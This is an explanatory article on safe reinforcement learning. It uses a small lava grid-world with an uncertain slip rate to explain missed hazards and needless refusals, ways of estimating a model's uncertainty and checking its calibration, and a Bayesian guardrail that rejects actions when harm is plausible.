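# Safe reinforcement learning with an unreliable model: how an agent can decline unsafe paths in a grid-world

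## What does it mean for an agent to decline an unsafe path?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer program, called an agent, learns by trial and error how to act. Each time the agent acts, its environment changes and it receives a number, the reward, that scores the result. Over many attempts, it learns to act in ways that bring more reward. Researchers have used this method to train programs that play backgammon and Go, and to control robots. An agent that loses a board game can play another, but a robot that drives into a furnace can't try again. Safe reinforcement learning is largely the study of such irreversible mistakes. Where they are possible, an agent needs to be able to decline a course of action that could bring reward but may end in harm.

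Researchers usually model the agent's situation as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each action in each state, a starting state, and the transition probabilities T(s′ | s, a), which give the chance of ending up in state s′ after taking action a in state s. "Markov" means that this chance is assumed to depend only on the present state and the action, not on how the agent got there. Much of the research on safety uses grid-worlds, simulated environments in which the agent moves one cell at a time. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), which presents a set of test environments from the AI company DeepMind, compares the layout to a chess board. In the simplest grid-worlds, the state is just the agent's position.

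A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the field, defines the agent's goal as finding the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards. The expected sum is an average over possible outcomes, weighted by their probability, so a policy can have a high expected sum despite a small probability of disaster.

A path, which technical papers call a trajectory, is a sequence of states and actions from a starting cell. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) uses "trajectory" only for sequences that happen in the real environment and calls a sequence the agent only imagines a "rollout". An agent that declines a path bases that decision on a rollout alone.

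To imagine a path, the agent needs a model that predicts the next state and reward for each action. Murphy describes the true transition probabilities as usually unknown, so the agent has to estimate them. It records what followed each of its actions and fits a model to the record, typically by choosing the parameters under which the recorded outcomes are most likely (*RENEW*, 2026). *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) defines such a model by its use, which is to improve a policy by predicting the results of actions. A good model improves safety because the agent can find out that a path ends in lava without walking it.

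In a lecture at the University of Alberta, Marlos C. Machado attributes model errors to randomness in the environment, the approximations in a learned function, and changes in the environment itself. Too little data can also make a model wrong, even without a neural network. Suppose a floor makes the agent slip on one move in five. About a third of the time, the agent will still make its first five moves without slipping (0.8⁵ = 0.33). If it estimates the chance of slipping only by counting slips, its estimate will then be zero.

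### Seeing every cell is not knowing where a step leads

Murphy's survey distinguishes uncertainty about the environment's state from uncertainty about its transition probabilities. When the agent's observations reveal the full state, the environment is fully observable, and the Markov decision process above describes it. Otherwise, the agent is uncertain about where it is or what is around it. Even in a fully observable world, the agent can be highly uncertain about the transition probabilities.

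In *Frozen Lake*, a standard test environment from the Gymnasium software library, the map shows every tile as start, goal, solid ice or hole. When the slippery setting is on, the player moves in the intended direction only with a certain probability and otherwise slides to one side. The map doesn't show that probability. *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?* (2026) uses a version with the opposite difficulty, in which the slip probability is fixed at 0.1 but the holes are hidden, so the agent has to infer where they are. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) uses a slippery grid in which the planner has only a range of possible slip probabilities for some moves.

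### A grid with an uncertain floor

Fifteen cells are enough to show the difficulty. In the diagram, S is the start, G the goal and L lava.

```
top row       .   .   .   .   .
middle row    .   .   .   .   .
bottom row    S   L   L   L   G
```

The layout is a smaller variant of Gymnasium's *Cliff Walking*, a 4-by-12 grid with a cliff between start and goal. *Cliff Walking* is based on an example in Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning. A player who steps off that cliff returns to the start and continues. Here, entering the lava counts as harm and ends the episode (one attempt from start to finish).

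The agent sees the whole grid and its own position. The short route takes six moves, going up one cell, right four times along the middle row, and down into the goal. The long route climbs to the top row before turning right and takes eight moves. A route that changes rows partway across also takes eight.

The sensible route depends on the floor. When the agent moves right, it lands with probability p in the cell beneath the one it aimed for. All other moves work as intended. The probability p is 0.01 on a dry floor and 0.2 on a slippery one. The agent does not know which floor it is on, and on the evidence so far it gives the dry floor a weight of 0.9 and the slippery floor 0.1. These weights reflect the agent's ignorance, and more experience would push them towards 0 or 1. The slips themselves are random, so they would continue even if the agent knew p exactly.

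How dangerous is the short route? Its harm probability is the probability that an agent setting out along it ends up in the lava. Four of its six moves go right. The first three aim at cells directly above lava, so a slip on any of them is fatal. The fourth aims at the cell above the goal, and a slip there drops the agent into the goal one move early. To survive, then, the agent has to make three moves without slipping. Each succeeds with probability 1 − p, independently of the others, which gives

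harm probability = 1 − (1 − p)³.

This is 1 − 0.99³, or 3.0%, on the dry floor and 1 − 0.8³, or 48.8%, on the slippery floor. The six moves and the map are the same in both cases.

The long route never reaches the lava on either floor. A slip from the top row lands the agent in the middle row, and since upward moves do not slip, it can climb back before it moves right again. Slips therefore affect only the number of moves. If the agent always climbs back before moving right again, the route averages 8.4 moves on the slippery floor, because each of the first three rightward moves has a 0.2 chance of adding a step and the last has a 0.2 chance of saving one.

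### Safe paths and two ways to be wrong

To judge whether a path is safe, the designer has to set a tolerance, the highest harm probability that he or she will accept. In this example the tolerance is 10%. A path is safe if its harm probability, under the true dynamics of the environment, is within the tolerance. The long route is safe on both floors. The short route is safe on the dry floor but unsafe on the slippery one. It becomes unsafe when the slip probability p exceeds about 3.5%, the point at which its harm probability, 1 − (1 − p)³, reaches 10%.

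The agent has to decide without knowing what the floor is like, so it may accept an unsafe path or action, called a missed hazard, or decline a safe one, called a needless refusal.

| | Agent takes the short route | Agent declines the short route |
|---|---|---|
| Dry floor (3.0% harm) | Correct | Needless refusal |
| Slippery floor (48.8% harm) | Missed hazard | Correct |

These definitions depend on probabilities, not on what happened in a particular episode. An agent that takes the short route across the slippery floor accepts a hazard every time, even though it reaches the goal slightly more often than not. An agent that falls into the lava on the dry floor has been unlucky but has made neither error. A handful of episodes is therefore not enough to estimate the error rates. A needless refusal is especially hard to notice because the agent never finds out what would have happened on the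 path it declined.

Most researchers treat missing a hazard as a worse error than refusing a safe path. *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning* (2019), which places an agent in 5-by-5 grids with one lava cell, counts running out of time as an acceptable failure and entering the lava as an unacceptable one. That ranking is hard to dispute in the fifteen-cell grid, where a needless refusal adds only two moves. But the harm from a needless refusal depends on what other routes are available. Without the top row, an agent that declined the short route would never reach the goal.

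Declining a path can also make an agent less safe. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an agent with a shield, a component that restricts it to choices from which it can still meet a stated safety requirement. The shield relied on a learned model. Early on, the agent found an imperfect route that the model rated as fairly safe compared with states the agent had barely visited. The shield then kept the agent on that route, even though there might have been a safer one in unexplored territory. If so, the agent was needlessly refusing the better path and taking the larger risk.

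### What the agent does instead

An agent in a Markov decision process must act at every step, so declining a path means choosing a fallback. In the grid, the obvious fallback is the long route. Even after two moves along the middle row, the agent can still climb to the top, though by then it has taken two of the three risks.

An agent most often declines an unsafe path by taking another action. In *SEVI* (2026), when a block-pulling robot's next task action could destabilise the stack, a separate recovery policy returns the robot to a safer configuration before the task resumes. The baseline shield in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) is much cruder. It replaces an unsafe action with a fixed alternative, regardless of how this affects the agent's performance.

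The agents in that study can also stop, as one of their five actions. Stopping is safe in the fifteen-cell grid because the lava doesn't move, but it would be dangerous on a motorway. Even in the grid, an agent that stops for good fails at its task. Under the scoring used by Leike and colleagues, an agent that does nothing can therefore score lower than one that reaches its goal unsafely.

The agent can also ask a person whether a path is safe. Leike and colleagues accept human feedback, demonstrations and advice as part of a solution to their environments, as long as nobody comments on the agent's behaviour in the final evaluation environment. On the uncertain floor, a truthful answer to "is it slippery?" would settle whether the short route is safe, but someone has to be there to give it.

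### Why a penalty for lava is not enough

A simpler approach would be to make the penalty for entering lava large enough that the agent learns to avoid it. Test grids do penalise hazards. Gymnasium subtracts 100 points for stepping off the cliff, and *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (2026) uses the same penalty for entering the hazard at the centre of a 4-by-4 grid.

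An agent planning with a model multiplies the penalty for lava by the probability of lava that its model predicts, so the penalty can fail to deter it if the model is wrong. Suppose the fifteen-cell grid gives a reward of 50 for the goal, −1 for each move and −100 for lava. Without slips, the short route is worth 44 points and the long route 42. On the slippery floor, an agent that knows p = 0.2 expects to lose 48.8 points to the penalty on the short route, so it takes the long one. The agent that made five moves without slipping and estimated p as zero predicts no chance of lava, so it deducts nothing and takes the short route. It would do the same if the penalty were a million, because it would still multiply the penalty by zero.

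The penalty does affect an agent whose model is right. On a floor that the agent correctly predicts is dry, a penalty of 100 lowers the short route's score by about 3 points on average, which is more than the 2 points the route saves. The agent therefore takes the long route, even though the short one is well within the 10% tolerance. A heavier penalty makes agents that predict the hazard correctly refuse more paths needlessly, and it does not help the other agents detect the hazards they miss.

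An agent learns from a penalty after incurring it. If it falls into the lava often enough during training, it will learn to predict such falls. That may be acceptable in a simulator, but it doesn't help when the agent can't recover from the first fall.

Planning can also make a model's errors more dangerous than they would be if the agent chose its routes at random. *RENEW* calls this problem "model exploitation", where a policy that the agent optimises inside an imperfect model can come to depend on exactly the transitions the model gets wrong, because those errors inflate the predicted reward. For example, if the agent compares a hundred routes and its model misses a hazard on one of them, that route will look better than it should, and the agent is more likely to choose it.

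### The lava and the island in DeepMind's gridworlds

In 2017 DeepMind's researchers tested how agents behave when a hazard that carries a penalty appears in an unfamiliar place. *AI Safety Gridworlds* contains nine environments of at most ten cells by ten. Each has a reward function, which the agent receives, and a performance function, which is hidden from the agent and measures what the designers want. In some environments the two differ, so the agent can earn reward by doing the wrong thing. In the lava and island environments they are identical, so a badly written reward cannot explain an agent's failure there.

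The lava environment tests distributional shift, a difference between the conditions in training and those in use. The agent has to cross a bridge over a lava lake. It trains on one layout, and in the test the bridge moves up or down by one cell. Leike and colleagues withheld other layouts from training because an agent that had practised on many of them would not need to generalise very far. They thought the agent could succeed either by using what it observes at each step to steer around the lava, or by learning in training to keep as far from the lava as possible, so that a small shift would do no harm.

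The researchers trained two then-recent algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps each. The best possible score in the lava environment is around 40. In the test layout, where the lava had moved, Rainbow averaged −72.5 and A2C −78.5, even with the worst quarter of runs excluded. Some agents ran straight at the lava, while others bumped into the same wall until time ran out. *Specifying AI safety problems in simple environments* (Leike, Krakovna and Orseau, 2017), DeepMind's summary of the work, notes that the agents had learned to avoid the lava during training, where touching it brought a negative reward and ended the episode. The agents' input at every step included a number for each cell of the grid, so it showed the lava's new position.

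Neither algorithm in this test plans with a learned model. Both learn more directly which actions lead to high reward, so the test shows that a penalty learned in one layout may not carry over to another, but not how well an agent could use its uncertainty to decline unsafe paths. The average score also combines failing to reach the goal with entering the lava. An agent that spends a whole 100-step episode against a wall loses 100 points without touching the lava. *Safety-Focused Reinforcement Learning Using Risk-Sensitive Coupled Control* (2026) avoids this problem in its own gridworld by reporting the probability of reaching the goal separately from the probability of entering an unsafe state.

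The island environment is about safe exploration, which means staying out of danger while still learning. A robot has to reach a goal on an island, and it breaks if it enters the water. At every step the agent receives its distance to the nearest water cell, counted in horizontal and vertical moves. The designers wanted that distance to stay above zero from the first training episode onwards. Both algorithms learned to reach the goal, and both stepped into the water more than 100 times on the way. They had the warning available throughout, but neither had any mechanism for acting on it. (When Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, gave text versions of both environments to language models with no training on them, the models nearly solved the island and still did badly on the lava.)

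## How can the agent tell that its model is unreliable?

The agent in the fifteen-cell grid has a model that predicts how often it will slip, and it must judge from its own records how far to rely on that prediction. It gets no warning like the one in DeepMind's island environment, where agents were told their distance to the water at every step.

### Chance and ignorance

Researchers divide uncertainty into two kinds. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance in the environment and remains however much the agent learns. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data, so more observations can reduce it. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrate the difference by comparing a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone may be equally unsure about both, but can look up the word in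 a dictionary.

If the agent knows that the floor has a slip rate of 0.2, all its remaining uncertainty about the next move is aleatoric. If it doesn't know whether the rate is 0.01 or 0.2, it also has epistemic uncertainty, which is what makes it hard to tell whether the short route is safe.

A single predicted probability can't express both. With a weight of 0.9 on the dry floor and 0.1 on the slippery one, the agent's average slip rate is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.029. The agent might have measured another floor so often that it knows the slip rate there is exactly 0.029. On either floor, it predicts a 2.9% chance of slipping on its next move. But on the measured floor the short route has a harm probability of 8.5%, which is within the tolerance, while on the uncertain floor the true figure is either 3.0% or 48.8%. After a slip on the measured floor, the agent should still predict 2.9%.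 A slip on the uncertain floor should raise the weight on the slippery floor from 10% to 69%, and the predicted chance of another slip to 14%.

*From Predictions to Decisions* (Wen, Osband and colleagues, 2021) shows that two agents can agree about a single outcome but differ when they predict several outcomes together. In its example, one agent believes that a coin lands on tails a third of the time. Another believes that the coin always lands the same way, with a one-third chance that it always lands on tails. Both give tails a probability of 1/3 on the next toss. For ten tails in a row, the first agent predicts a probability of about 1 in 59,000, while the second still predicts 1 in 3.

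To keep the two kinds of uncertainty apart, an agent needs several candidate models, not just their average. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, give the usual formula for splitting the variance of a prediction:

total variance = average of the models' own variances + variance of the models' mean predictions.

The average of the models' variances estimates the aleatoric part, and the variance of their mean predictions estimates the epistemic part. If a slip counts as 1 and a normal move as 0, a model with slip rate p has variance p(1 − p). On the uncertain floor, the aleatoric part is 0.02491 and the epistemic part is 0.00325, for a total of 0.02816. The measured floor has the same total, but all of it is aleatoric, so an agent that looked only at the total could not distinguish the two floors. The epistemic part is only 12% of the uncertainty about the next move on the uncertain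 floor, but it determines whether the short route is safe.

### Counting slips

In a small grid, the agent can measure its ignorance by counting. Suppose it makes n moves to the right without slipping. If the slip rate is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The agent can rule out every rate that would have made the record less than 5% likely. The highest rate left is the 95% upper confidence bound:

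upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Moves without a slip | Upper bound on the slip rate | Harm probability of the short route at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 95% |
| 20 | 14% | 36% |
| 86 | 3.4% | 9.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 8.6% |

The agent therefore needs 86 moves without a slip before the bound brings the short route within the 10% tolerance. It can make them on the top row, where a slip does no harm. But even on a dry floor, where the slip rate is 0.01, the agent gets through 86 moves without slipping only 42% of the time. If it slips once, it needs 136 moves in all to reach the same conclusion.

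This method ignores the designer's belief that the slip rate is either 0.01 or 0.2. An agent that trusts that belief learns much faster, because 20 clean moves cut the weight it gives to the slippery floor from 10% to 0.16%. But the belief may be wrong. A floor with a slip rate of 0.1 would produce 20 clean moves 12% of the time. An agent that considers only 0.01 and 0.2 would then conclude that the floor was dry, even though the short route across it has a 27% probability of harm.

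The count-based bound assumes that the slip rate is constant, that moves are independent, and that the agent doesn't keep testing until it gets the result it wants. Most importantly, it assumes that untested cells behave like tested ones. If only the middle row is wet, even a thousand moves along the top row without a slip are no evidence about the middle row. *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Chenreddy and Delage, 2026) describes the same problem in large datasets, using the example of a machine that wears out. An operator who always replaces the machine early will collect plenty of records, but hardly any of them will show how a worn machine behaves.

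### Ensembles, dropout and distance

Counting works when the agent returns to the same situation many times. A robot with a camera almost never receives the same image twice, so it needs a neural network to generalise from similar ones. An ordinary network outputs a prediction with no indication of how much data supports it.

The most common remedy is an ensemble. The designer trains several networks on the same task, each starting from different random weights and often with a different random sample of the data (a technique called bootstrapping). Where data are plentiful, training pulls the networks towards the same prediction. Where data are scarce, their different starting points can leave them far apart. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, turns this into a number in two steps. If network m predicts the next state f_m(s, a) for action a in state s, the agent first averages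 the M predictions and then averages their squared distances from that mean:

μ(s, a) = (1/M) Σ f_m(s, a)

u(s, a) = (1/M) Σ ‖f_m(s, a) − μ(s, a)‖²

The disagreement, u, estimates epistemic uncertainty. The same calculation works for predicted slip rates. If five networks predict 1%, 1%, 2%, 16% and 20%, their mean is 8% and the square root of u is about 8 percentage points. If all five predict 8%, the mean is the same but u is zero. *JUCAL* (2026) draws this contrast for networks that classify inputs. The uncertainty is aleatoric when every network spreads its probability evenly over the classes, and epistemic when each network is sure of a different class.

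An ensemble of five networks takes about five times as much computation to train and run as one network, though the members can run in parallel. Chenreddy and Delage note that reliable estimates often require a large ensemble. They instead use the epinet from *Epistemic Neural Networks* (2021), which needs less computation. An epinet is a component added to a conventional network to estimate its uncertainty.

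Dropout needs only one network. During training, it switches off a random selection of the network's units on each pass, so the network depends less on any one of them. Designers normally turn it off after training. If they leave it on, the same input gives a slightly different prediction each time, and the agent can run the network repeatedly and measure the variance of the predictions. Training takes no more computation than usual, but every decision requires many passes.

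In an early application to safety, Lütjens, Everett and How (*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty Estimates*, 2018) combined a bootstrapped ensemble with dropout to steer a simulated vehicle around moving obstacles that stood in for pedestrians. The networks predicted the probability of a collision for each possible short movement. The vehicle chose the movement with the lowest weighted sum of the mean predicted probability, the variance of the predictions, and the time left to the goal. A hundred passes through the networks took 32 milliseconds on average on a cloud computer with two virtual processors.

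Lütjens and colleagues then altered the vehicle's observations in ways not seen in training. Its uncertainty score, 0.36 under training conditions, rose to 0.82 when they added noise and to 2.41 when they hid the obstacle's position. The vehicle had fewer collisions than a version that ignored the variance in three of the four new conditions, and about as many in the fourth, where observations went missing at random. In another test, however, they trained the vehicle among obstacles that cooperated in avoiding it and then introduced ones that didn't, and the uncertainty score did not rise significantly. They suggested that the uncooperative obstacles might not have looked new to the networks, or that dropout underestimated the uncertainty.

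A Bayesian neural network is more principled. The designer gives every possible setting of the network's weights a prior probability, and the data then raise or lower that probability according to how well the setting predicts them. The earlier calculation with two floors gave a Bayesian posterior over two models. The exact calculation is infeasible for a large network, so researchers approximate it. Jiménez and colleagues point out that two popular approximations, the Laplace approximation and variational inference, often cover only networks close to a single good solution and miss others that also fit the data. They also find the choice of prior for large networks rather arbitrary.

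With a distance measure, the agent checks how far a new input lies from the training data, usually in terms of the network's internal features, without comparing models. The Mahalanobis distance, for example, measures this relative to how widely the data vary in each direction. It takes little compute and the agent can calculate it before moving, but it measures how familiar the input is, not whether the prediction is right. On the uncertain floor, a cell in the middle row looks much like the cell above it, so the distance would be small even if only the middle row were wet.

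Vakalis (2026), in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, compared distance with disagreement on learned models of a simulated running animal. Vakalis scored each signal by its rank correlation with the model's errors, which is 1 when the signal puts the errors in the right order and about 0 when it is no help. Across three models, disagreement scored 0.776 and distance 0.521. A fixed combination of the two did slightly worse than disagreement alone. In a separate family of models, disagreement scored 0.678 when the actions came from a policy trained for the task, but only 0.027 when random actions led to unfamiliar situations, where an agent would most need the signal.

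### Checking the numbers

A model's predicted probabilities are calibrated if they match how often the predicted events happen. For example, among moves with a predicted 10% chance of slipping, about one in ten should end in a slip. To check this, a researcher runs the model on data it was not trained on, groups the predictions by size, and compares the average prediction in each group with the observed frequency of slips.

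Calibration is measured on average, so a calibrated model can still make dangerous errors in particular grids. Suppose that nine grids in ten are dry, one in ten is slippery, and the average chance of slipping across all of them is 2.9%. A model that predicts 2.9% for every grid is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't distinguish the slippery grids from the dry ones. Hüllermeier and Waegeman make a similar point about medicine, where a patient wants to know how reliable a test result is in her own case, not for patients in general.

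When the model predicts a quantity such as a position, researchers can check its coverage, meaning how often outcomes fall within the predicted range. If the errors follow a bell curve and the predicted standard deviation is right, 68% of outcomes should fall within one standard deviation of the prediction and 95% within two. The average absolute error should be 0.80 times the standard deviation.

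Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, applied these checks to a published model of a walking four-legged robot. The model is an ensemble of five predictors, and its designers subtract the predictors' disagreement from the reward so that the robot's policy avoids situations the model predicts badly. Singh compared the model's predictions with the ten 20-second episodes of simulated walking published with it. For forecasts of up to 100 steps, or two seconds, the rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.90. But only 4.6% of outcomes fell within one standard deviation of disagreement, instead of the expected 68%, and even for forecasts one step ahead only 16% did.

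One reason is that the five predictors share a common core and 89% of their parameters, so a mistake in the core affects all five. Singh also trained ensembles of fully separate networks, whose disagreement still understated their error, but by less. On a small test set, their squared error one step ahead was 2.6 times what their disagreement implied, compared with 7.6 times for networks with a shared core.

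The model's estimate of aleatoric uncertainty was worse because of a flaw in its training objective. Each predictor outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. The training program drew a random sample from that prediction and penalised its squared distance from the true outcome y. On average, this penalty equals (μ − y)² + σ². Training could always lower it by shrinking σ, so it pushed σ towards zero regardless of the real noise.

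The factor needed to correct the disagreement was 6.6 for one step and 31 for a hundred, so no single constant works. Singh fitted a separate factor for each forecast length on nine recordings and tested it on the tenth. (Conformal methods choose such factors in a way that can carry a statistical guarantee.) Singh's factors brought coverage close to 68%. At 100 steps, however, two standard deviations still covered only 84% of outcomes instead of 95%, because large errors, the ones that put a robot in danger, were more common than in a normal distribution.

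A good ranking by uncertainty may be enough for an agent that only has to choose the less uncertain of two routes. To apply a 10% tolerance, the agent needs the probability of harm itself. A ranking can also support a simple cut-off if the worst errors come with clearly higher uncertainty. In *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, a 2025 paper on learning from recorded data, the rank correlation between ensemble uncertainty and error was below 0.6 in 5 of 18 set-ups, but one fixed threshold still separated the regions with severe errors from the rest.

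### Agreeing on a wrong answer

Disagreement fails most seriously when every member of an ensemble makes the same mistake. If the agent that has made five moves without slipping uses five models that each estimate the slip rate by counting, all five estimate zero. Bootstrapping doesn't help, because any resample of those five moves also contains no slips. The ensemble's disagreement is therefore zero, while the count-based bound still allows a slip rate of up to 45%.

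The neural networks in an ensemble start with random differences, so they rarely agree completely, but they can still make the same mistake. Jiménez and colleagues trained an ensemble on artificial data in which one region had almost no noise but a curve that was hard to learn. Standard training techniques favour smooth solutions, and the networks all missed the curve in much the same way. Because they disagreed little there and modelled their errors as noise, the ensemble underestimated epistemic uncertainty and overestimated aleatoric uncertainty. Disagreement also doesn't measure how much the predictions would have changed with a different dataset. Jiménez and colleagues measured this by drawing 20 datasets and training 10 networks on each, and found that the ensemble's estimate was too low. They recommend treating any estimate of epistemic uncertainty as a lower bound.

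An agent can't rely on a network's predicted probability to tell whether a prediction is correct. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show an image classifier that mislabelled one picture as a typewriter keyboard with 83% certainty and another as a stone wall with 88%. Training rewards a network for giving high probabilities to correct answers on the training data, but it doesn't directly limit the probabilities for inputs far from those data. In many common networks, these probabilities get closer to 0 or 1 as the input moves further away.

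Khan and Šiljak (2026), in *Nothing to Disagree About*, tested an ensemble on a floor that became slippery. In their simulated task, a round pusher moves a T-shaped block. A fixed vision network converts each image into a list of numbers, and the ensemble's three separately trained predictors forecast the next list. They also trained a small network to translate the forecasts into block positions, so that they could measure errors in pixels. They made 200 runs for each change in conditions and paired each with an otherwise identical run without the change.

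Under normal conditions, disagreement predicted one-step-ahead error fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.56. When the floor became slippery partway through a run, so that the block kept sliding after a push, prediction error rose to 2.79 times its normal level, but disagreement fell to 0.77 times its normal level. An alarm that would go off in 5% of normal runs went off in only 2% of the slippery ones. A change in lighting, which did not affect how the block moved, raised disagreement by 13%, more than any physical change did.

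This happened because the training data contained only one level of friction. On that floor the block moved only while the pusher touched it, so the predictors could do well without learning to infer the block's motion from earlier images. Khan and Šiljak confirmed this by replacing the earlier images with copies of the current one, which removed all signs of motion. The original published model, which they tested alongside their own three, had almost the same error on the slippery floor as before. The block's motion is the only evidence that a floor is slippery, and all the predictors ignored it. Khan and Šiljak therefore doubt that a more varied ensemble would help. Disagreement clearly moved in the wrong direction in this test, but the test covered a single task and three lightly trained predictors, so other ensembles may do better.

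One signal, the gap between the predicted and the observed next step, roughly doubled on the slippery floor. An agent can monitor this gap without relying on its model's confidence, but only after moving. That would be soon enough on the top row of the fifteen-cell grid, but directly above the lava, the first slip would end the episode.

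## Should the agent act on its average prediction or on the worst plausible one?

An agent with several candidate models still has to make one decision. In the fifteen-cell grid, the short route has a harm probability of 3.0% on the dry floor and 48.8% on the slippery one. The simplest way to combine these figures is to average them, using the agent's weights of 0.9 and 0.1:

0.9 × 3.0% + 0.1 × 48.8% = 7.6%.

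The average predicted probability of harm is within the 10% tolerance, so an agent that acts on the average takes the short route. A more cautious agent with the same data, models and tolerance acts on the highest probability of harm under any floor it still considers plausible. That probability is 48.8%, so this agent declines the short route.

Whether the averaging agent has made a mistake depends on whether the tolerance limits average harm across many grids or the risk in each one. If the agent faces a thousand such grids, a hundred of them slippery, and always takes the short route, it ends up in the lava about 76 times, 27 on dry floors and 49 on slippery ones. That meets the goal of a designer who wanted to keep harm across all thousand grids below 10%. But a path is safe only if its harm probability is within the tolerance on the grid's actual floor. By that standard, the agent has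 missed a hazard in each of the hundred slippery grids. The cautious agent misses none of them, but it needlessly refuses the short route in the nine hundred dry grids.

The averaging agent would also decline if it gave the slippery floor a weight above about 15%. The cautious agent ignores the weight as long as the slippery floor counts as plausible, so its behaviour depends on what the designer counts as plausible.

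### A guardrail with a plausible set

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) describe a guardrail, a component that checks each action an agent proposes and rejects it if it might be too dangerous. They compare the problem to a committee whose members each have a theory of the world. One member is right, but nobody knows which. A majority vote fails when that member is in the minority, but the most pessimistic member's estimate of the harm can't be lower than the correct member's. However, a large committee will probably include someone who expects disaster from everything, so the guardrail uses a single number as a cutoff to exclude members whose theories fit the evidence too badly.

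To do this, it lists the agent's models from the most to the least probable, given the data so far. The designer chooses a number α between 0 and 1. A model belongs to the plausible set if

its weight ≥ α × (its own weight + the weights of all more probable models).

When α = 1, the set contains only the most probable model. As α approaches 0, it includes more of the others. The guardrail computes the proposed action's harm probability under every model in the set and rejects the action if the highest probability exceeds the tolerance.

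The paper's Proposition 4.5 guarantees that this highest figure is rarely too low. Suppose α is smaller than δ times the prior weight of the true model, meaning the weight it had before the agent saw any data. Then, with a probability of at least 1 − δ,

true harm probability ≤ highest harm probability in the plausible set,

for every action and at every moment, however long the agent runs. The observations don't have to be independent of each other, which is important because an agent's own choices affect what it observes.

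The proof relies on the fact that Bayesian updating rarely lowers the weight on the true model by much. Suppose the floor is slippery and the agent starts with a weight of 0.1 on that model, so the reciprocal of the weight is 10. With probability 0.8, the next move is clean, the weight falls to 0.082 and the reciprocal rises to 12.14. With probability 0.2, the agent slips, the weight rises to 0.69 and the reciprocal falls to 1.45. The average reciprocal after the move is 0.8 × 12.14 + 0.2 × 1.45 = 10.0, the same as before it.

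Ville's inequality (1939) limits how likely a positive quantity is to ever rise by a lot if it doesn't rise on average. Here, it means the reciprocal of the true model's weight has at most a δ chance of ever reaching 1/δ times its starting value. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the true model's weight never falls below δ times its prior weight. In that case, if α is smaller than δ times the prior weight, the true model always passes the test for the plausible set, because the weights in the brackets never add up to more than 1. The highest harm probability in the set is then at least as high as the true one.

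Now set α to 0.05 on the uncertain floor. At the start the slippery floor has a weight of 0.1, which is more than 0.05 × 1, so it belongs to the set and the agent declines the short route. The agent then makes ten test moves along the top row without slipping. A dry floor produces such a record 90.4% of the time and a slippery one 10.7% of the time, so the weight on the slippery floor becomes

(0.1 × 0.107) / (0.1 × 0.107 + 0.9 × 0.904) = 0.013.

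This is below 0.05, so the slippery floor leaves the set and only the dry floor remains. The guardrail then allows the short route, with a harm probability of 3.0%.

If the floor is in fact slippery, the bound behind that decision is guaranteed only about half the time. The true model then had a prior weight of 0.1, so the condition α < δ × 0.1 requires δ to be more than 0.5. The agent would wrongly rule out the slippery floor nearly that often, because it does so after just four clean moves, and an agent on a slippery floor starts with four clean moves 41% of the time. (An agent that always completes ten test moves before it decides does better, but the proposition also covers agents that may act at any moment.) To raise the guarantee to 95%, the designer has to set α below 0.005, and the agent then needs 15 clean moves instead of four.

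If the floor is dry, the same α of 0.05 gives a guarantee of 94%, because the dry floor had a prior weight of 0.9. The protection is therefore weakest against hazards that the designer thought unlikely, and there is none against a hazard with a prior weight of zero. For example, if the slip rate is really 0.1, neither of the agent's models is true, so the proposition doesn't apply.

### The exploding bandit

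Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail on a bandit, a decision problem in which the agent repeatedly chooses among several options, called arms. Their bandit had ten arms, each with ten features that could be present or absent. The agent could see which features each arm had, but not which features were worth a point. Pulling an arm gave a reward equal to its total points plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1, and the agent gradually learned from these rewards which features earned points.

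If a reward exceeded a threshold, the bandit exploded and the episode ended. The researchers set the threshold at about the average reward of a typical best arm. An arm whose average reward equals the threshold causes an explosion half the time, so seeking high rewards led the agent to arms that were likely to end the episode. This design was meant to imitate situations in which what the user wants, such as profit, conflicts with safety.

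An episode lasted at most 25 steps, and the researchers ran 10,000 episodes with each of four guardrails. Every guardrail rejected arms whose estimated chance of exploding was above a tolerance, and the episode ended if it rejected all ten. They differed in how they made the estimate:

- One averaged over all the possible lists, weighted by their probability.
- One took the highest figure in the plausible set, for various values of α.
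- One found the list with the highest product of weight and harm probability, and used the harm probability under that list. The paper proves that this works eventually if the observations are independent, which they weren't here.
- One cheated by using the true list.

With α close to 0, the plausible-set guardrail rejected almost every arm. Few agents died, but they earned little, even when the tolerance was fairly high. With α close to 1, it rarely rejected anything and agents often died. They earned more for taking those risks, but at a tolerance of 10%, so many died early that their rewards began to fall. For values of α in between, the guardrail performed much like averaging, sometimes doing better on both reward and deaths and sometimes worse on both. The guardrail designed for independent observations was about as conservative as the plausible set with a low α.

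Many agents died even with the cheating guardrail when the tolerance was 10%, because it checked each step separately. An agent that takes a 10% risk of death 25 times has a 93% chance of dying.

These results give no clear reason to prefer the plausible set to a plain average. But the experiment favoured averaging, because the agent's prior was exactly right. The researchers drew the hidden list at random from 1,024 equally likely ones, and the agent gave each equal weight at the start. They didn't test an agent with a bad prior, where caution should help most.

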